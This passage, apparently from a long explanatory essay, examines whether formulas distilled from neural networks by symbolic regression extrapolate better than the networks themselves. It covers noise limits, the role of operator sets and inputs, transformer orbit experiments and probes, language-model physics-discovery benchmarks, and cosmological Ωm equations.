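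The inflaton collection is a reason to doubt this. All 71 formulas, many of them speculative, describe the same quantity, so at most a few can be right. Yet they follow nearly the same pattern as the established equations, with a slightly slower fall of e^(−r/4). The pattern seems to describe what physicists write at least as much as how nature behaves, so fitting it adds little to a formula's credibility.

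### When the data can't single out the true formula

Even if every law of nature were short, preferring short formulas would find the right one only if the data were good enough. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues worked out a limit. They compared the true formula with the simplest possible rival, a constant, and asked how much noise it takes before the constant has the shorter description. For large N, the answer is approximately

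s = √[⟨δ²⟩N / (2Δ + (p − 1) log N)]

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true function over the training range, p is its number of constants, and Δ is how many more nats its form costs than the constant's. Suppose there are 100 measurements, and the true formula has three constants and costs 10 nats more. The limit is then about 1.85 times the function's own standard deviation. Beyond that noise level, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone, because a formula that says nothing about the inputs is a more economical description.

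This is an upper bound, and rivals can start to beat the true formula at much lower noise levels. In one of the team's simulations with 100 measurements, they began to do so in some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and above 2 they did so in virtually all of them. Predictions inside the training range were still nearly as good as the noise allowed, because the noise was far larger than the difference between the formulas.

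The same reasoning applies to rivals that are much better than a constant. Suppose a false formula has as many constants as the true one, takes Δ fewer nats to write down, and differs from it by a typical amount δ over the training range. The true formula has the shorter total description only if N is greater than about 2Δs²/δ². With Δ = 5 and noise ten times as large as δ, that takes about 1,000 measurements. If the false formula is twice as close to the true one, it takes about 4,000. The s² term also explains why halving the errors in the cosmological simulation reduced the number of measurements required from about 1,000 to a few hundred.

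δ describes the difference only inside the training range. Two formulas can be so close there that no realistic amount of data would distinguish them, yet differ by a factor of thousands elsewhere, as xˣ and the standard law do. A search that prefers short formulas then picks the shorter one, which can be the wrong one. Training a network first doesn't remove this limit unless the network's design adds knowledge that the data lack, because the network learns from the same noisy data.

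The solar-system data were nearly free of noise, and the preference for short formulas picked the true formula over a longer one that predicted the same orbits. The dark-matter team had more than 200,000 halos, so a shortage of data was probably not their main problem either. But the calculation assumes that one of the candidate formulas generated the data, with independent random noise added, and nobody knows whether any short formula generated the dark-matter data.

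## The view that the choice of operators and inputs does the work

A search can only return formulas built from its operators and inputs. Researchers choose both before the search begins, and their choice determines much of what the formula will predict outside the training range. On this view, a distilled formula extrapolates well mainly because researchers chose the right operators and inputs.

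### What the operators allow

If the operator set contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, every formula with one input is a polynomial. A polynomial that isn't constant can't level off, because it eventually rises or falls without limit. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, give the example of a cooling object. A polynomial closely matched the temperatures of the first 35 minutes but then predicted that the object would become colder than the room. A formula that PySR found from the same data extrapolated better.

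Division lets a formula level off or decay as 1/x or 1/x². Exponentials allow faster decay, and sines allow a pattern that repeats forever. Several of these behaviours may fit the training data about equally well. If the operator set allows only one of them, the search will return that one.

The operators also determine which formulas count as short. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, compare cos x with 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24, the start of its power series. In a search that has cosine as an operator, cos x takes two nodes. The polynomial takes 17 nodes of arithmetic, and no polynomial equals cos x exactly. The two differ by less than 0.0014 between −1 and 1, but at x = 2π, cos x is 1 and the polynomial is about 46.

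On this view, whether cos x is the simpler function depends on which operators a program has. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a difficulty for the idea that simplicity is independent of vocabulary. Goodman, a philosopher, called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with green and blue swapped) would find green just as artificial, since they would define it as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

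The same thing can happen with force laws. Suppose one search program has the built-in functions sq(r) = 1/r² and lin(r) = 1/r. Another has mix(r), which equals 1/r² up to r = 1 and 1/r beyond, and xim(r), which is the other way round.

| Law | In the program with sq and lin | In the program with mix and xim |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r² everywhere | sq(r), 2 nodes | IF(r < 1, mix(r), xim(r)), 8 nodes |
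| 1/r² up to r = 1, then 1/r | IF(r < 1, sq(r), lin(r)), 8 nodes | mix(r), 2 nodes |

If all the training data have r below 1, both laws fit equally well, and each program returns the law that is shorter when written with its own operators. At r = 10, one law predicts a force of 0.01 and the other 0.1. A preference for short formulas can't tell us which law to choose, because which formula is shorter depends on the operators.

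Laws of this kind can be serious proposals. In 1983, the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed that gravity changes from 1/r² to 1/r where accelerations become very small, which would explain the high speeds of stars in the outer parts of galaxies without dark matter.

### The choices in the two main experiments

The solar-system search could use only the four arithmetic operations, but Lemos and colleagues also gave it the distance r as an input. This mattered more than it might seem. In terms of the displacements x, y and z, one component of Newton's force is

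F = −G M₁M₂ x/(x² + y² + z²)^(3/2)

The power of 3/2 involves a square root, which those operations can't produce. Including r as an input lets a short formula in that search equal Newton's law, which no formula of any length could do otherwise.

The four operations also allow only whole-number powers. The search could return 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r³, but not 1/r^2.001. Over the whole range of distances in the data, a force with an exponent of 2.001 would differ from Newton's by only about 1%, well below the network's typical error. So the network's forces established only that the exponent was close to 2, and it came out as exactly 2 because the operators allowed no other value nearby. The search also had no exponential function, so it could not have returned the modified law of gravity with the factor e^(−r/λ), even if that law had been true.

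The dark-matter search had more operators, including powers with any exponent, which is how the formula came to contain its exponent of about 20. With a power operator, r²⁰ takes three nodes. With the solar-system search's operators, r²⁰ alone would take 39 nodes (20 copies of r and 19 multiplications), just under that search's limit of 40 for a whole formula.

Cranmer and colleagues point out that people had also prepared the formula's inputs, by grouping the simulation's grid of densities into halos and reducing the data to handmade features. The mass of a halo, the most useful input in the formula, exists only because astronomers had decided what to count as a halo.

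Some evidence suggests that a narrow operator set isn't essential. In the 2020 tests on simulated forces, the search used the same wide operator set as for dark matter. For a 1/r² force in three dimensions, it still returned (0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³, which has the right form and a whole-number exponent that nobody had imposed, though the researchers had again supplied r. But the wider set also allowed more mistakes. The false formula whose force jumps at the plane Δz = 0 needs the if-then function, so the solar-system search, which lacked that function, could not have produced it.

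Comparing a formula with its network therefore partly means comparing their building blocks. The solar-system formula could use division and r directly, while the network had to build the same law from tanh curves. If the formula extrapolates better mainly because of its building blocks, a network with better ones should extrapolate well without anyone turning it into a formula.

### Networks with better building blocks

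Xu and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, tested this in a toy simulation of stars that attract each other by gravity. They trained a graph network on 10,000 examples to predict each star's velocity a moment later. In the training data, the stars were always at least 30 metres apart. One test placed them 1 to 20 metres apart, and another doubled the range of masses.

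One version of the network received only the masses, positions and velocities. Another also received this quantity for each pair of stars:

mⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ|³

The extra input contains no new information, since the network could have computed it from the others. The network that had this input predicted much better outside the training range, though the difference was smaller within it. A star's acceleration is a constant times the sum of these inputs, so the network only had to learn a weighted sum, which ReLU networks can often extend correctly. The input is 900 times as large at a distance of 1 metre as at 30 metres, but the acceleration still depends on it linearly.

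This shows that inputs can be responsible for good extrapolation. But the extra input is Newton's law of gravitation without its constant, so there was nothing left to discover about how force depends on distance. The solar-system search received r, a much smaller hint.

Operations inside a network can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues also trained graph networks to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a web of connections. The webs had 20 to 40 points in training and 50 to 70 in testing. The networks extrapolated better when they took the smallest of the messages from neighbouring points than when they added the messages up. The standard method for this problem also repeatedly takes the smallest of several sums.

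Repeating patterns are another test, because ordinary networks can't continue them. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) replaced the usual activation function with one called Snake, x + sin²(x), which rises in waves. Trained on weekly temperatures from the Japanese island of Minamitorishima, a Snake network continued the seasonal cycle with the right period, while tanh and ReLU networks made no meaningful predictions.

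Ziyin and colleagues also trained networks on the Wilshire 5000, an index of the US stock market, from 1995 to January 2020, and tested them on the next four months. The Snake network had a mean squared error of 0.0089, against 0.0113 for a ReLU network and 0.0215 for the best of four standard statistical models. Run further ahead, the Snake network forecast a long recession that would end around early 2022. But US share prices were back at record highs by August 2020 and rose through most of 2021. A network built from periodic functions tends to predict cycles whether or not the data's source is cyclical, and the four-month test didn't reveal this problem.

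Periodic building blocks also don't guarantee success even on periodic data. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that Snake networks consistently failed to continue periodic signals, and that earlier successes depended on knowing the frequency in advance. In one experiment, a single Snake unit was trained on data from another Snake unit whose frequency setting was 1. The trained unit's setting started between 0.7 and 1.3, but ended at 1 in only a small fraction of runs. Larger networks often raised the frequency and used the function's almost straight overall shape to connect the training points.

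A different input worked best in their comparison. They trained populations of small networks, each with its own guess p at the period, and fed each network x mod p, the time since the latest cycle began. The guesses improved over successive generations. A network whose only input is x mod p must give the same outputs every p units, so once p is right, the extrapolation follows from the choice of input.

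### Equation learners

In 2016, Martius and Lampert built a network out of the operations that appear in formulas. The units of their equation learner multiply two numbers, take a sine or cosine, apply a sigmoid, or pass a number on unchanged. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a formula that a person can read off the network.

They compared it with an ordinary tanh network on several problems. Inside the training range, both had errors close to the noise level of 0.01. These are the average errors in the region reaching out to twice the training range:

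| Problem | Operators | Equation learner | tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Include the sine it needs | 0.016 | 0.364 |
| Made-up formula | Include a cosine it doesn't need | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| The same formula | Cosine removed | 0.011 | 0.40 |
| Pendulum on a cart | Lack the division it needs | 0.180 | 0.195 |

The made-up formula was ⅓[(1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]. With cosine available, nine out of ten runs produced an approximation that failed outside the training range. Removing cosine cut the error by a factor of about 30, with the same data, training method and preference for few terms. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the operator set can determine whether a formula extrapolates.

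The true equations for the pendulum on a cart divide by sin²(x₂) + 1, but the equation learner had no division operator. Far from the training data, the equation learner was hardly better than the tanh network. Closer to the data, up to one and a half times the training range, its error was 0.062, more than three times the tanh network's 0.018.

Another of their problems shows how operators affect length. The true formula contained x₂ multiplied by a cosine, which needed at least six units. The equation learner found a sum of two waves that closely approximates this product for x₂ between −2 and 2 and needs only five units, so selecting for short formulas led to the false one. It extrapolated well in the test, which ended at 2, but it would fail for large enough x₂ because the product keeps growing with x₂ and a sum of two waves doesn't.

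*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added division to the set of operators. On the cart problem, the median error over ten runs fell from 0.17 to 0.06, while a tanh network had an error of 0.18. The worst run had an error of 4.20, higher than the 0.96 from predicting zero every time.

Besides adding division, Sahoo and colleagues used about 40 measurements from the extrapolation region to choose between the candidate formulas. During training, they also penalised formulas whose predictions in that region became implausibly large. In tests on eight randomly generated formulas, the method mostly failed to find the correct formula without the 40 measurements. So the right operators made it possible to find the true formula, but the method usually needed data from outside the training range to select it.

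The 2026 version of the equation learner, by Garmaev and colleagues, uses complex numbers as weights, which lets training get around the points where a denominator passes through zero. On (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80), whose denominator is zero at a point inside the training range, its mean squared error outside that range was about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The 2018 version's error was 1,800, even though it also had division. But it did badly on an ordinary quadratic too, so its settings may not have suited these tests. The new version still has difficulty learning sines and cosines over wide ranges.

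### When the true term is missing

The role of the operators is especially visible in SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms, such as x, x², xy and sin x. The program expresses a system's rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms and sets most of the weights to zero. This is fast because the program only has to find the weights. But as Kahlmeyer and colleagues note, such a method can't recover anything outside its chosen terms. It also can't adjust constants inside a term, so a library that contains log x still can't produce log(2x + 1).

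Garmaev and colleagues ran SINDy on their ten test formulas, which were ordinary functions and not systems changing over time. The data contained no noise. These are some of the mean squared errors, averaged over five runs:

| True formula | SINDy, inside the range | SINDy, outside | PySR, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Square root of a quadratic | 0.13 | 130 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ |
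| Logarithm of a quadratic | 1.1 | 1,700 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

SINDy extrapolated almost perfectly when its library contained the right terms. When terms were missing, its error was at least a thousand times as large outside the range as inside. For the square root, the true values outside the range lie between about 5 and 15, and SINDy was typically off by 11. An error of 0.13 inside the range is a clear sign that something is missing if the data has no noise, but a researcher could easily overlook it in data with realistic noise.

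However, a missing term doesn't always show up outside the range. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the values are 10,000 and about 10,005, too close to distinguish with slightly noisy data. If the library had no logarithm, a search might well return x², which would extrapolate very well to large x while leaving out a term that could matter a great deal scientifically.

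### What is left for the data to show

Defenders of distilled formulas can reply that researchers don't choose operators at random. Martius and Lampert included multiplication because it is arguably the most common operation in physical equations after addition, and they avoided products of many factors because those are rare. Symbol counts in known physics equations support this kind of choice. An operator set roughly summarizes what has worked in physics over several centuries, so it carries knowledge about the world.

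Goodman proposed a similar solution to his puzzle. He argued that we should prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions, which makes it better entrenched. By that standard, 1/r² is a better building block than mix(r). Cranmer's later view is close to Goodman's. He counts a model as simple when its parts have proved useful elsewhere.

The reply seems right but incomplete, because researchers also choose operators for convenience. Martius and Lampert left out division because it is awkward to train, although it is common in physics. They had a reason to remove the cosine from the search for their made-up formula only because they already knew the answer. Someone searching for an unknown law can't tell which operator is leading the search to a wrong formula.

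Some researchers prefer to state their knowledge explicitly. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of operators as an implicit constraint that is too weak to exclude false formulas. In its method, a language model and human experts write rules, for instance that bacteria grow poorly in extreme heat or acidity, and the search increasingly penalises formulas that break them. On a bacterial growth problem, PySR's error was 0.15 inside the training range and 0.71 outside it. A method in which a language model proposes formulas without such rules had errors of 0.005 and 0.022, and Xiao and colleagues report that theirs did better still. Their proof that the rules help assumes that the true formula obeys them.

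Knowledge that goes into the operators and inputs belongs in the starting odds and shouldn't be counted again as a finding. The data must still supply enough information to pick one of the remaining formulas, which can be a lot. The solar-system search tried over a hundred million formulas, and picking one out of a hundred million takes about 27 yes-or-no answers (fewer if many of the formulas were equivalent). The data determined the 1/r², among other things.

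A formula with the wrong parts may still fit data inside the training range, so that data can't show that the operator set was adequate. Extrapolation is a better test. Errors outside the range were large when the equation learner lacked division or SINDy lacked a square root, so a very small error far from the data is evidence that the operators could at least closely approximate the truth in that region. It is weaker evidence about which of the formulas they can build is the true one. The dark-matter search had an if-then function and comparisons, so it could also have built the sharp 20-unit cutoff of the hand-designed formula, and that formula would probably have passed the same test.

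## The view that physics built into the network does the work

On this view, a distilled formula succeeds because of the physics that researchers build into the network's design before any search begins. The graph networks in the dark-matter and solar-system experiments add up messages just as forces add up, and Lemos and colleagues had to build in Newton's second law before their search could find Newton's law of gravitation.

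One way to test this view is to train a general-purpose network with no built-in physics on orbits and see whether a search still finds a law in it.

### Accurate orbits, meaningless forces

Keyon Vafa and three colleagues ran this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star half to five times the Sun's mass. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a fixed ellipse. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions in a plane, at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones.

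A transformer's design includes nothing about forces or accelerations, yet the network predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for a force law. They fine-tuned the network, by training it further on a smaller set of new data, to output the strength of the star's pull on a planet. The new data came from 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. The two points from each test system made up for this.

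Finally, they ran PySR on the network's predictions for the test systems, five times, with a different sample of 1,000 points each time. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. These are two of the five formulas that came back:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)

The first formula contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. No simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, this formula gives practically the same force everywhere. In the second, a heavier star pulls less strongly.

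The search could find the right answer. For comparison, the team used a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. PySR returned Newton's law all five times when run on that model's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This probably reads too much into the formulas. All five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set. If random draws give unrelated formulas, the predictions most likely don't follow any short formula, and the search fitted whatever pattern each draw happened to contain. Either way, there was no law to distill from this network, even though it was very accurate.

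### The inductive bias probe

The network might have failed only on forces, so the team designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A small set of examples never fully determines a function, so a network's predictions for other inputs show which functions it tends to learn. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its current state, which consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. A network that has learned this should make similar predictions for two planets in nearly the same state, whatever new task it has to learn.

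The team first made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. The input was part of an orbit, and the output was a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the planet's state, with different weights for each data set. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each set, then ran all 100 copies on the same new orbits. For every pair of inputs x and x′, they measured how similar the copies' outputs were:

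I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D. The result is zero if every copy gives the same output for both inputs, and more negative the more the outputs differ. Finally, they calculated the same quantity for a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer extrapolates from the state, the two sets of values should agree.

They agreed poorly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in very similar states. The probe only checks whether the extrapolations depend on the right things. It doesn't check whether any single prediction is correct, because 100 examples allow many reasonable extrapolations.

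The network may have done poorly because the planets were much lighter than their stars. The team therefore trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. They also made the probe easier by including two outputs from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The results were still poor, and the search for a force law returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

The team found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

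### Three causes, and two descriptions of an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to how it received positions, how errors built up, and how many past positions it could use.

The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and treated the bins as separate symbols, like words. At the start of training, neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones, so the network must learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best-fitting weighted sum of its internal numbers for each bin matched the true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. In the network's representation, a circular orbit becomes four fuzzy clouds. The network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance when it represents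 distances so inaccurately.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of this internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of symbols in the training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

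The original team had found that ordinary numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the second cause, accumulating error. Small errors grew over a whole orbit until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

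The network still didn't represent forces precisely. The third cause was its context, the number of past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the star and the time step Δt is short, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the third is the change due to gravity. A network given only two positions has to learn something like the third term, but one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

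To find out which of these the networks did, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed sun and used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), with the weights chosen to match some known quantity. These are the approximate R² values:

| Context | Force | Parameters of the ellipse | Long-run predictions |
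|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The parameters are the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector for its direction and elongation. At intermediate context lengths, the networks fell between the two. Longer contexts made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder to read.

Accurate prediction did not require the force law. The network whose activations matched the ellipse predicted better in the long run, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions averages out small errors, whereas a step calculated from two positions passes them on. A modest assumption, that only the recent past matters, determined which description the network learned.

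### Reading a force out of a network

A linear probe can show that a quantity is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether a network trained to predict a pendulum's motion used the pendulum's energy, which a probe could read from the activations with an R² of 1.00. They replaced the part of the activations that the probe read with the corresponding part from a swing with a different energy. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have changed with it, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in prediction was −0.01. When they trained an extra output to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on energy, the correlation was 0.97.

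The same happened with orbits under a 1/r² force, where the correlation was −0.02. An orbit's energy determines the length of its ellipse's long axis, so a network may contain that length without using it. But the pendulum network received the complete state at every step, so it did not need the energy. Fitting an ellipse is more useful for a network that receives a hundred noisy positions, and that network's better long-run predictions suggest that it does something similar. The case that the network uses the force is stronger, because the next position itself includes the change due to gravity. Liu and colleagues did not try replacing either quantity.

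Liao and Cao also found that, among networks from which a probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly, those that used it extrapolated much more accurately to data from another distribution. Two such networks differed in accuracy by a factor of 7.2.

The original result also depends on how one looks for the force. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer unchanged and fitted only a linear probe for the force. On 50 test sets, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was only 0.05, and the network predicted a repulsive force for Jupiter. They conclude that the transformer had contained an approximation of the force and that fine-tuning had erased it.

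They blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our solar system, but it may not explain the five meaningless formulas. According to the original paper's appendix, those came from a network fine-tuned on systems whose stars had many different masses.

The repeat experiment did not produce Newton's law either. PySR's best formula for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. Neither mass multiplies the 1/r² term, whereas both do in Newton's law. A simpler formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that increases with distance. The probe's average error was about 25%. The transformer seems to have contained more information about forces than the first experiment suggested, but neither team could distill the law from it.

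### How much of the discovery was in the assumptions

One reading of these results is that the discovery was already in the assumptions built into the network. Limiting a network to two positions amounts to assuming that a planet's present position and velocity determine its motion, which is a large part of what Newton's second law adds to Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues tried a context length of two because they knew that Newtonian mechanics has this form. Someone without that knowledge who chose the context length by the accuracy of long-run predictions would have ended up with the ellipse instead.

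The step from Kepler's third law to Newton's inverse-square law of force is very short for anyone who already accepts Newton's second law. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels developed internal frequencies that matched Kepler's third law. The frequency f varied as a^−1.4991, close to the exact exponent of −3/2, where a is half the length of the orbit's long axis. For a circular orbit, a is the radius and the planet's acceleration towards the star is 4π²f²a. Since f² is proportional to 1/a³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/a². To conclude that the force also follows an inverse-square law, one must already assume that forces produce accelerations.

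On the other reading, the assumptions are so general that finding the exact force law is still an achievement. Two positions would also be enough to predict the motion of a ball on a spring, or of a planet under a force that falls off as 1/r or 1/r³. A context of two positions therefore does not favour 1/r², and the network must have learned the dependence on distance from the data. A physicist studying an unknown force could reasonably make the same assumption, since many known systems obey equations of this kind.

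The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the law. The idea that there is a force to calculate came largely from the assumption, and how the force depends on distance came from the data. How impressive the result is depends on which part a researcher didn't already know. A physicist looking for a new force today usually has the idea of a force but doesn't know how it depends on distance.

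Built-in physics can't by itself explain why a formula would extrapolate better than its own network, because the formula and the network share that physics. In the solar-system experiment, both relied on Newton's second and third laws. Such physics can help both extrapolate, and it can explain why the network contained a clean law to distill. The formula's advantage must come from something else, such as the network's small errors in the part it had to learn.

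### The advantage nobody has tested

Liu and colleagues expect that a network that computes forces will do better in radically new conditions than one that fits ellipses. They compare the ellipse-fitting network to someone who has seen only grey elephants and can't predict what a pink one will do. But they present this expectation as speculation, and they tested both kinds of network only on orbits like those in the training data.

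The expectation is plausible for some changes. If a collision altered a planet's velocity, a network with a context of two positions would need only two positions after the collision to continue the orbit correctly, while a network with a context of a hundred would still have many positions from the old ellipse.

For other changes, the advantage is less clear. The training orbits covered distances from 0.1 to 3.6 in the simulation's units. Outside that range, a network that computes forces still has to extrapolate the force, and it may do this as badly as other networks extrapolate curves. The sun's mass was also the same in every simulation, so neither network could learn the effect of a heavier sun. Liu and colleagues didn't distill a formula from either network, so their experiment doesn't test whether a formula would have handled these cases better.

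All of this evidence comes from particular networks trained on simple simulated orbits, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose network can never learn a force law without help. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a position paper on automated discovery, leaves open whether larger models and more data would be enough, and recommends designing networks to look for mechanisms.

### Language models in worlds with altered physics

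Large language models have a different kind of built-in physics, because Newton's laws appear throughout their training text. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three of these models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, and the formulas distilled from these predictions were wrong.

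More recent tests change the laws of physics so that a model can't succeed by recalling them. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, such as forces that change over time or come from hidden particles. The model places test particles, observes their noisy paths, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it needs accurate predictions and a good explanation. Another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts.

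Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts, compared with 22% and 36% for GPT-5.5. As with the ellipses, accurate predictions didn't require the right law. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models, with a typical squared error of 0.2% of the variation in the particles' paths, yet its explanations scored only 0.59 out of 1 on average. Its predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments, but its explanations didn't. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants.

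Those models were told that they were looking for a law and that it might be unfamiliar. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead had 12 language models explore simulated worlds with altered physics, without a research task or any hint about what had changed. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered laws in 16.7% of cases, and the other eleven models never did. In the exploration records, models left anomalies uninvestigated or identified the altered laws only in part. The two tests use different worlds and models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but being told that there is a law to find may itself help considerably.

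## Whether formulas also extrapolate better in other fields

The dark-matter formula stayed accurate on the densest halos, while its network's error more than doubled. This single result could be due to luck or to something peculiar to halos. If formulas generally extrapolate better than networks, they should also do so in other fields when researchers test both on the same data outside the training range.

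Researchers rarely just compare a formula with the network it was distilled from. Sometimes they adjust the formula to the new data but leave the network as it was, and sometimes they fit the formula directly to the data and compare it with a network it didn't come from.

### Estimating how much matter the universe contains

In *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) distilled a graph network that estimates Ωm, matter's share of the universe's energy. The network's input is the position and speed of each halo in a simulated cube about 120 million light years wide. The team trained the network on simulations from a program called Gadget, with Ωm between 0.1 and 0.5, and then replaced its parts with five equations.

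The network's average error was 6.4% on Gadget simulations it hadn't seen, and the equations' error was 6.7%. Always answering 0.22 would give an error of about 38%. The equations PySR originally found had an error of 7.1%, which the team lowered to 6.7% by rewriting two of them by hand to depend only on the difference between two halos' speeds.

The team next tested both on halos from other programs, which solve the same equations of gravity with different approximations. The network's error was about 7% and the equations' about 8%. For two programs that also simulate gas and stars, both errors were about 7%. With a different method of identifying halos, the error was 8.8% for the network and 9.2% for the equations. The equations had no advantage on average, but they did better in some borderline cases, such as lists that included the smallest halos used in training, where the network's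 estimates were skewed and the equations' were not.

An earlier network already worked on other programs before anyone distilled it into a formula. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, successfully tested a larger version on five other gravity programs and four with gas. With two more properties of each halo as inputs, it could extract more information but no longer worked reliably on other programs. The choice of inputs seems to have mattered more here than the choice between a network and a formula.

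In the 2023 paper, the team applied equations they had derived only from dark-matter halos to galaxies in six sets of simulations. The network's estimates were biased in all six, and the team counts this as a case where the equations extrapolate better.

But at first the equations failed too, with predictions for galaxies off by a different amount in each set. The equations scale each object's speed as (speed − 189)/δ, in km/s, and initially used δ = 129, the spread of halo speeds in the training data. The team then tuned δ separately for each set, using the known values of Ωm. For one set, δ became 99.6, which makes differences in scaled speed 30% larger. After this tuning, the average errors ranged from 4.1% to 16.2%.

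The network receives speeds rescaled in the same way, so the team could have tuned δ for it too, but they did so only for the equations. Adjusting that one constant was enough to make the equations work, but it might also have been enough for the network. The adjustment doesn't yet help with real galaxies, because tuning δ this way requires already knowing Ωm. Shao and colleagues leave finding another way to tune it to future work.

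The lowest error, 4.1%, comes from 64 simulations that all have Ωm = 0.3, so much of the accuracy is due to a constant that centres the predictions on 0.3. The largest errors come from sets in which many lists contained fewer galaxies than any training list had halos. The last equation adds up quantities over every object in the list, which probably explains why its estimates were too low for short lists. When the team dropped all lists outside the training range of about 1,000 to 6,000 objects, the error for one set fell from 15.4% to 9.8%. But the equations did badly on the dropped lists, which were the ones that tested extrapolation in the number of objects.

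In the training simulations, opposite faces of the cube are joined, so a halo at one edge has neighbours at the other. When the team tested the formula on cubes cut from a larger simulation, without joined faces, its predictions were off by about 0.19 from a true value of 0.31, so it needed a second new constant.

### A chaotic system

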